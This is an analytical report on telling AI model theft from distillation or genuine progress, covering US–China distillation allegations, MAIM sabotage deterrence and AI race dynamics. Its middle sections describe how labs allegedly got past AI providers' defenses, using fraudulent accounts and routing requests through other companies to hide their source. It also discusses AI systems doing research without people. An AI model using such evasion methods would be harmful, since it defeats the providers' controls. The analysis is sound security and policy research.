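Home-grown progress usually leaves evidence. Before a strong model appears, A would expect to see weaker versions, papers about parts of the method and job advertisements for the right specialists. A stolen model could appear without any of these. But a secretive program may also publish nothing about a model it built itself, and a company can write a false history for a stolen one. The Pangu technical report described training on 13 trillion tokens, but Zhang's result casts doubt on the report's account of where the model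 came from.

Staff movements fit nearly every explanation. If one of A's engineers joined B shortly before B's jump in capability, that person might have brought stolen files, or just experience and good judgment. Theft might also happen without any visible move, because a spy is more useful while still working for A. If B hires from A's companies every month, someone will have moved shortly before any jump.

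A good human source can settle questions that no measurement can, as Vetrov did for Soviet technology theft, but a poor one may be repeating rumors. *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, by dworks, describes an anonymous account written after the accusation against Pangu. Its author claimed to work on Huawei's models and said that another team had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as original. The claim about Qwen agrees with Zhang's later test. Without that test, readers would have had little reason to believe an unnamed author who might only have read the accusation.

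If A closes the leak before B's next release, that release can help show whether B relied on theft. A competent B should keep improving, while one that relied on stolen weights should slow down. But B could also keep up by using a second spy, or slow down for reasons unrelated to theft.

The timing of several releases may be more useful. Suppose A finishes two models a year, and B's jumps always come within two months after one of them. Those periods cover a third of the year, so three unrelated jumps would all fall within them only about 4 percent of the time. A should use the dates when it finished its models internally, because distillation could produce the same pattern after public releases.

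### A table of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed a method for this kind of problem called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he describes in a chapter of the same name in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with help from colleagues who think differently, then lists the evidence and checks each item against every explanation. Listing the explanations matters most for hidden theft because, as Heuer warns, people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities.

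Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps an analyst choose between explanations. A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. In Heuer's method, analysts rate evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation and change their beliefs according to how diagnostic it is (Dhami et al., 2019). They should favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

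The table applies this method to B's jump. "Fits" means the item would be unsurprising under that explanation, and "against" means it would be surprising.

| Evidence | Stolen weights | Stolen methods | Distillation | Own methods | Hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's weights match A's secret weights | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| B's model knows A's planted codes | Fits | Against | Against | Against | Against |
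| B's model shares odd errors with one A never released | Fits | Unclear | Against | Against | Against |
| Others reproduce the gain from B's paper | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Against |
| B keeps up after A cuts off its access | Against | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| A thorough count finds too few chips for training | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |
| B's model writes like A's or uses its name | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
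| A's former employees work for B | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| B jumps ahead | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last three items fit every explanation, although they may attract the most attention. The first two best distinguish between the explanations, and both require access to B's model. No item clearly separates stolen methods from B's own. To tell these apart, A would need a human source or signs of the theft in its own systems.

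The table is cruder than Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, a jump was 80 percent likely under theft and 30 percent likely under better methods, but in the table it "fits" both. A may also be tempted to count entries, as if a matching style were as strong evidence as matching weights. The table is most useful for deciding what to look for next. A can then estimate probabilities for the few items that help distinguish theft from better methods.

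### If the rival keeps the model secret

If B never shows the model to outsiders, A loses most of the best evidence. A can't compare answers or weights, and there is no paper for others to reproduce. A can still count B's chips, but running a stolen model for a small group takes far fewer chips than training one, so B's data centers may look ordinary.

A's own records then become more important. Access logs, unusual outgoing traffic and an employee's unexplained copying can point to a theft without any information from B. But they may show only that a file left A's systems, not who received it or whether anyone managed to run it.

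A human source inside B could fill that gap without bringing out the whole model. Zhang's test begins with the token lists alone, which for Qwen2.5-14B take up about 1.6 gigabytes, or roughly 5 percent of the model. Zhu and colleagues can also test individual layers. If the source copied just one of these parts, A could compare it with its own weights to find out whether B had A's model.

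## How much Chinese AI models owe to American ones

Chinese AI developers have caught up with American ones faster than many Americans expected, and American companies and officials attribute part of this to distillation. This case is only a partial test of how people misjudge a rival whose theft is hidden, because distillation is not weight theft and American companies have detected much of it. Even so, observers disagree about how able the Chinese developers are.

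### DeepSeek's surprise in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which seemed competitive with OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that this set off a debate about whether China had found a fundamentally better approach. Many people called it a Sputnik moment. Like the satellite in 1957, R1 was a real achievement that anyone could check, but people could learn much less from it about the program behind it. For instance, the $6 million covered only a final training run, not the research and experiments before it.

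R1 is an imperfect example of hidden copying because the allegations were public almost as soon as it was released. In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled those models. Observers therefore had a second explanation for R1, but no figures to judge it by.

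Some Americans later treated that explanation as established. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and noted that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve the model. That doesn't show how much of R1's ability came from that external data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and said it had detected new methods of getting around its defenses. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had hidden the source of their requests by sending them through other companies.

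Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The table divides that total among the companies on the assumption that their exchanges were equally long.

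| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | Reasoning and grading other answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | Tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 122–325 billion | Coding and tool use |

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares Lambert's estimated total with the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that R1 learned to imitate during one stage of its training. CNAS calculates that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude," but a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. More importantly, the Chinese companies did not take equal shares. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, so it probably got fewer tokens from Claude than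 that dataset contained. It may have taken many more from OpenAI's models, and CNAS thinks the American companies detected only part of what went on.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the newest model's answers, but Anthropic could not see how much they improved MiniMax's own model. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

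Anthropic also argued that people who couldn't see the distillation were wrongly taking Chinese progress as evidence that American export controls on chips had failed, much as country A misread country B's jump. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it supports export controls and competes with the companies it accused. It had good evidence of the copying, but much less for its claim that Chinese advances depended on it "in significant part."

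### The White House memorandum of April

On April 23 the White House's science and technology office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Michael Kratsios, the presidential technology adviser who wrote the memorandum, warned that distillation could produce models that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reports.

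If Kratsios is right, an observer could misjudge both how good a rival's model is and who deserves credit for it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 that month and found it further behind American models than DeepSeek's reported results suggested. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of tests, which was fixed in advance and included unpublished ones, V4 was about eight months behind, according to CAISI (2026). V4 scored 97 percent on one set of competition math problems, against 92 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On an unpublished software test, it scored 44 percent, against 60.

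The day before the memorandum, a Senate committee heard a more cautious view of distillation from Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. She argued that distillation can speed up or replace some steps of training, mostly by supplying data, but can't copy a whole model. She also said that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps, so her view is an informed judgment.

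### Kimi K3 and the accusation that it copied Fable

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead "gone." Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months.

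The following week the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Four senior officials, including Kratsios and the treasury secretary, made similar claims, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

The release dates limit how much K3 could have learned from Fable 5. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. If a training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI supposes, Moonshot could not have had Fable's answers for most of K3's training unless it had earlier access. It could have used them near the end, when a fairly small number of good examples can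 help a lot, and used older Claude models before that.

K3 may also have been less of a jump than it seemed. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an online commentary, notes that a preliminary score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models in Epoch AI's capability index. Someone forecasting from that trend would not have been surprised. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and the commentary suggests that its practical performance was about what one would expect for its size. Making a model much larger does improve it, but Moonshot can't do that again every few months.

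### The September accusation and the November documents

At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials had also told Chinese regulators that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against real theft but promised nothing specific. In September, US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

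The account of the Chengdu meetings comes from a Reuters investigation in November, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to companies to distill American models.

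Much of this was public. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using two OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Still, someone who read only the finished model's test scores could miss how much it owed to OpenAI.

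The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University making a similar point, that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts." These comments are better evidence of dependence than American accusations, because Chinese researchers have little reason to exaggerate it. But the comments don't show how large the dependence is.

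### Evidence that the Chinese developers are good

Some Chinese developers' work would be hard to copy from another model's answers. Moonshot's K3 uses a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the rest. Cross (2026), in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*, reports Moonshot's claim that the design cuts the memory needed to keep track of earlier text by up to 75 percent. This makes it practical to give the model about a million tokens at once. Claude's answers don't reveal how to build this design. Moonshot could have learned the idea from a paper or from another company's employee, but it published K3's weights on July 27, so outsiders can examine the design.

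DeepSeek V4's running costs also suggest good engineering. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. This is weaker evidence than K3's design, because CAISI used the prices companies charge, which they can set low to win customers, and because distillation can itself make a cheaper model more capable.

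The number of strong Chinese companies matters too, because one good model might be luck. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it saw "growing depth" in the Chinese industry, with more companies building models close to China's best. By June 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had topped a world ranking for coding agents, and a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thought Kimi showed that Zhipu's success was "not a one-off." But several companies can distill the same American models, and CNAS points out that they can also distill one another's.

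Borrowing goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models, presumably because the models are good and cheap. This shows that the Chinese companies have made something useful. It shows less about who deserves the credit, since some of the models' skill might have come from Claude, an American model.

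### Why a model's strengths don't reveal their source

CNAS explains why nobody outside these companies can measure what distillation contributes. The decisive experiment would train the same Chinese model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts don't have the starting model or the developer's private training data, and the distilled data is scattered among the American companies whose models generated it. Even if analysts had all of this, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to next year's methods.

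Another way to look for distillation, or training on another model's answers, is to compare what the models are good at. Chinese models come closer to American ones on public tests of coding and scientific reasoning than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this if coding and science skills are easier to learn from another model's answers. But a developer with limited compute might also concentrate on coding and science because customers pay for them. CNAS concludes that the pattern can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict it.

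K3's hacking ability shows the problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, reported on July 23 that K3 was far below the best American models. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

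The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cited these results in support of the distillation charge. The inference is plausible because American companies restrict the help their public models give hackers, so anyone distilling those models would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot designed K3 for coding and office work, and might well have neglected hacking for that reason. Suppose an analyst thinks distillation and Moonshot's own work are equally likely to account for most of K3's gain. If weak hacking is 70 percent likely under distillation and 60 percent likely under Moonshot's own work, the test results raise the probability of distillation only from 50 to 54 percent.

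CNAS still thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such large campaigns if they got nothing from them. That is probably right, but they might run them for a small benefit, as the commentary on K3 points out about Moonshot. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, Moonshot's share of the Claude exchanges would have cost $320,000 to $850,000. That is tiny compared with a leading model's training budget, so Moonshot's willingness to pay it is weak evidence of how much the answers helped.

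CNAS thinks researchers could narrow the uncertainty by running smaller controlled experiments, studying what Chinese developers tell one another, and tracing the middlemen who resell access to American models. Comparing the models' weights wouldn't help, because a distilled model has its own.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from about one month to eight, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and CAISI each combine many tests into one scale that adjusts for question difficulty, then estimate how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's level. Epoch AI also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which is a rough guide to China's lag because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) relays figures for hacking from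 the UK's AI Security Institute.

| What the estimate compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 and American models, on tests in five fields (CAISI) | About 8 |
| Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 on average |
| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking (UK institute) | 4 to 7 |
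| Kimi K3 and American models, on Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 and American models, on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model in the same week. scaling01 prefers the longer lag because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is especially good at. Both rows leave out models that American companies had built but not released.

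All of these figures describe the past. China may take longer to reach today's American level than the Americans' head start suggests. By scaling01's projection, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Small percentages can be misleading when both models are near the top of a test. On one science test, DeepSeek V4 got 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96, which means GPT-5.5 made fewer than half as many mistakes.

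DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes a fall in China's estimated lag behind the US from as much as five years to a few months. Anyone who still believed the five-year figure when DeepSeek's R1 appeared would have been shocked and looked for either genius or theft to explain it. But Epoch AI's seven-month average lag covers the period since 2023, so on its index Chinese models were already fairly close before DeepSeek became famous.

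### Dividing the credit

People who have tried to estimate how much distillation contributes to China's progress have mostly ranked it against other causes rather than given a percentage. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The commentary on K3 calls distillation from Claude clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story."

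A rough calculation shows how these views might fit together. Suppose distillation cuts a tenfold compute gap by a factor of three, in line with Epoch AI's guess, and the effective compute behind the best American models grows between sixfold and fifteenfold a year, the range used earlier for countries A and B. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods would then trail by 10 to 15 months without distillation and by 5 to 8 months with it. The average lag Epoch AI measured, seven months, is within the range for a developer that uses distillation.

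On these assumptions, distillation roughly halves the gap, so the US official is partly right. But in the calculation, the Chinese developers' methods are also as good as the Americans', which would be a considerable achievement even if they learned many of them from American papers and former employees of American companies.

If Chinese developers have a tenth of the American leaders' compute, an observer who knew nothing about distillation would have to conclude that their methods are two to three and a half times as efficient as American ones, since they are only seven months behind. Some people concluded something close to this about DeepSeek in January 2025. The numbers depend heavily on a guess about distillation and on estimates of Chinese compute, which could be too low because of smuggled chips. If Chinese developers had a third of the leaders' compute, equally efficient methods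 would put them about 5 to 7 months behind, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain.

Cutting off distillation would be a better test than any of these calculations if nothing else changed at the same time, but Washington is also tightening its limits on chips and announced further restrictions in November. Ahmed attributes a possible nine-month lag to both kinds of pressure, so a wider gap in 2027 wouldn't show which had caused it. Comparing progress across different skills might help a little. A chip shortage should slow Chinese models in every skill, while the loss of Claude's answers should do most harm to the skills the companies were collecting, such as coding and tool use.

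## How the wrong explanation leads to the wrong response

The US government is trying to stop distillation and tighten its limits on chips at the same time, so it doesn't have to decide whether distillation or chips have helped Chinese developers more. A government with less money or attention would have to choose between the two responses, and its choice would depend largely on how it explained the rival's progress.

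### Matching the response to the cause

The table gives country A's options after country B's jump.

| What A thinks caused the jump | Response that fits | What happens if A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Find and close the leak | A slows its own researchers, may accuse innocent people, and does nothing about B's real strengths |
| Better methods | Spend more on research | If B is stealing, it gets the results too |
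| Hidden compute | Review export controls and look for chips that A missed | A hunts for data centers that don't exist, and honest buyers have more trouble getting chips |
| Ordinary progress | Improve the forecast | A leaves a leak open or underrates a stronger rival |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting AI projects against hostile states would take so much time and effort that the developer would become much less competitive. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

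The most harmful response may be to build faster while the theft continues. Suppose program B steals a model from program A every six months, each one finished two months before it is stolen, and A responds to B's jump in progress by working 50% faster. Over the next year, A makes 18 months of progress, measured at its old pace, instead of 12. The model B steals at the end of that year contains 15 months of this progress instead of 10, so B gets five of the six extra months.

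A's lead grows only from two months to three. If A had kept its old pace and closed the leak, B would have been 5.6 months behind after a year, as in the earlier forecast for a one-off gain. The American missile buildup gave Moscow a reason to build more missiles but didn't supply any, whereas A's faster progress gives B more to steal.

### Choosing what to fund first

Suppose A can fund only one response first, either a search for leaks or a research push. If B is stealing, leaving the leak open costs A 8. If B has really become more competent, failing to respond costs 3. These numbers are invented, but a leak could well cost more, because B can keep taking new models through it. If *p* is the probability of theft, A should put security first when

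8*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above 3/11, about 27 percent. The earlier posterior of 31 percent passes this test. At that probability, neglecting security has an expected cost of 2.48, and neglecting research has an expected cost of 2.07.

A should therefore look for a leak even though it thinks B probably stole nothing. Accusing B on the same evidence would be reckless, but A can search its own systems without making an accusation. An analyst who had already ruled out theft would never put security first, even if the loss from an open leak were 800.

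The 31 percent only narrowly passes the test. It came from a prior of 5 percent, and a prior of 4 percent would give a posterior of 26 percent, which fails. Nobody can estimate the chance of a hidden theft that precisely. The formula also assigns A a loss of 3 whenever there was no theft, although ordinary progress may need no response beyond a better forecast. If that loss is zero, the threshold falls to about 24 percent and a prior of 4 percent is enough. But if A's search would find only half of all leaks, while the research push would work perfectly, the threshold rises to 3/7, or 43 percent.

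Because the options have such similar expected losses, A may do better to gather more evidence before choosing. The test that compares how often two models give the same one-token answers had error rates of 7.3 percent. If A ran that test on B's model and put security first only after a match, its expected loss would fall from 2.07 to about 0.33. With a false-match rate of 30 percent, it would still fall to about 0.80. The test would be well worth running in both cases, provided that B let outsiders query its model and had not altered the copy much.

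### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A might also consider attacking B's AI program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state would watch its rivals' projects, largely by spying, and sabotage any it believed too dangerous. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes. MAIM threatens to stop a project before the rival finishes it, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

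Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will want to sabotage rival AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, because no state could trust a rival that alone had superintelligence. They also think sabotage is feasible, because data centers for leading-edge AI are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. The activity they most want to deter is "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

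Under MAIM, a state acts on what it believes about a rival's project, and a hidden theft could mislead it in either direction. A might see B's jump, conclude that B had started a recursion, and destroy data centers that were only running a copy of A's own model. B could then load the copy onto other chips and go on stealing. Or B might steal a model good enough to do AI research and start a real recursion with it. B would need many chips, but it could skip the large training run that A was watching for.

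Jason Ross Arnold describes similar errors that don't involve theft in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might miss an important new model design and respond too late. Arnold thinks the deterrence proposal relies too heavily on counting compute, chips and data centers, since better algorithms can also surprise rivals, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. A frightened state might attack on poor evidence because it thought war would be less bad than permanent domination, or because it expected its rival to reason the same way.

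Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that A could misjudge B even without MAIM, but a state that has prepared its sabotage and promised to use it can act on a mistake more quickly. Their better answer is that MAIM also includes talks about what each side would not tolerate, checks on where chips are, and eventually inspections of data centers. A could learn from an inspection that B had no crash program. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check, but Arnold worries about a much faster takeoff, perhaps within days, that would leave almost no time.

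Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* that states could not monitor MAIM's limits on AI development and that sabotage might not stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. That is some evidence that a vague threat can restrain a rival, but it doesn't help A decide whether B's jump should trigger sabotage.

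Hendrycks and Khoja also quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state that stops its AI program to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage happened. A state that stole its model has even less reason to stop, because an attack on its data centers would destroy chips but probably not every copy of the model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still push a rival to use safer methods and spend money on protection.

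### When a mistaken belief starts a race

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts by modeling competition between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. In that model, a wrong explanation of B's jump would not change A's response, because A would choose sabotage even if it knew everything about B.

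Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI race between states is a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. Suppose countries A and B each get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A should then hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that B will too. If B's stolen model convinced A that B had run a secret crash program, A might lower its estimate of that chance from 70 to 40 percent. A would then start racing, even though both countries would have preferred mutual restraint.

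Katzke and Futerman also argue that racing could provoke an attack. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, rivals have good reason to stop the project by force. They might hold off if they thought they could still win the race, and a rival that is successfully stealing from the leader might believe that. Better security could end that belief, which makes its effect harder to predict.

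### When better security looks hostile

MAIM gives A a reason not to tighten security too much when stopping the leak. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable balance of sabotage threats largely requires security strong enough to keep AI models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage each other's projects. If A shut out B's spies, B would find it harder to see or sabotage A's project.

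Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state hardened its projects while refusing transparency, others could take this as confirmation that its aims were belligerent. B might understand why A was tightening security, since B knows about the theft, but other nuclear powers might not. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' work or stealing their rivals' best models.

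The decision example left out the risk that better security would frighten other states. If their reaction added 1 to A's losses, the threshold for putting security first would rise from 27 to 36 percent, and the posterior of 31 percent would no longer exceed it.

But leaving a leak open is dangerous in a crisis too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised it through secret cyberattacks. For example, A could threaten B's data centers while B was reading A's plans for the attack. Rendall et al. add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win.

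A may be able to protect its weights and methods while letting other countries count its chips and check how it uses them. Agreed inspections would make this easier than spying would, since, as Arnold notes, a spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it.

Other proposals depend less on explaining the jump correctly. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Stronger networks and backup power would help A whether B had trained its model or stolen it, but they wouldn't close a leak, so A would still need to look for one.

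### What players do in AI strategy games

No government has yet had to respond to a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, so researchers use games to explore what one might do. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams that run governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments who think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI." They said this concern had grown over time.

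A might do the same if it expected B to pass it soon. But "sometimes" could mean a few games or most of them. The designers also built the game around a race, so it can't show how likely a race is, and players who start a war in a game lose nothing real. The finding is some evidence that people use force when they fear losing a race, but it doesn't help much in predicting how they would explain a rival's sudden progress.

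Axios also reports that players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. If real companies were as selective about reporting break-ins, a government might hear about a theft only after it had chosen its response.

RAND has run exercises in more realistic government settings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a simulated committee of top American security officials had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. Four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose a particular response. Even if only half of all such groups would choose it, four groups in a row would do so about 6 percent of the time. In another exercise in the series, participants worked with a simulated national security adviser to work out the implications of a crisis (Predd, Chessen and Smith,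 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

War on the Rocks argues that a wargame's value lies partly in how players reach their decisions, especially if they play it only once or twice. To study hidden theft, researchers could run a wargame in which several groups see the same sudden progress by a rival, but only some are told about unusual copying in their own country's laboratories. The groups given no hint would be the most informative, because researchers could see whether anyone suggested looking for a leak before the group voted to build faster.
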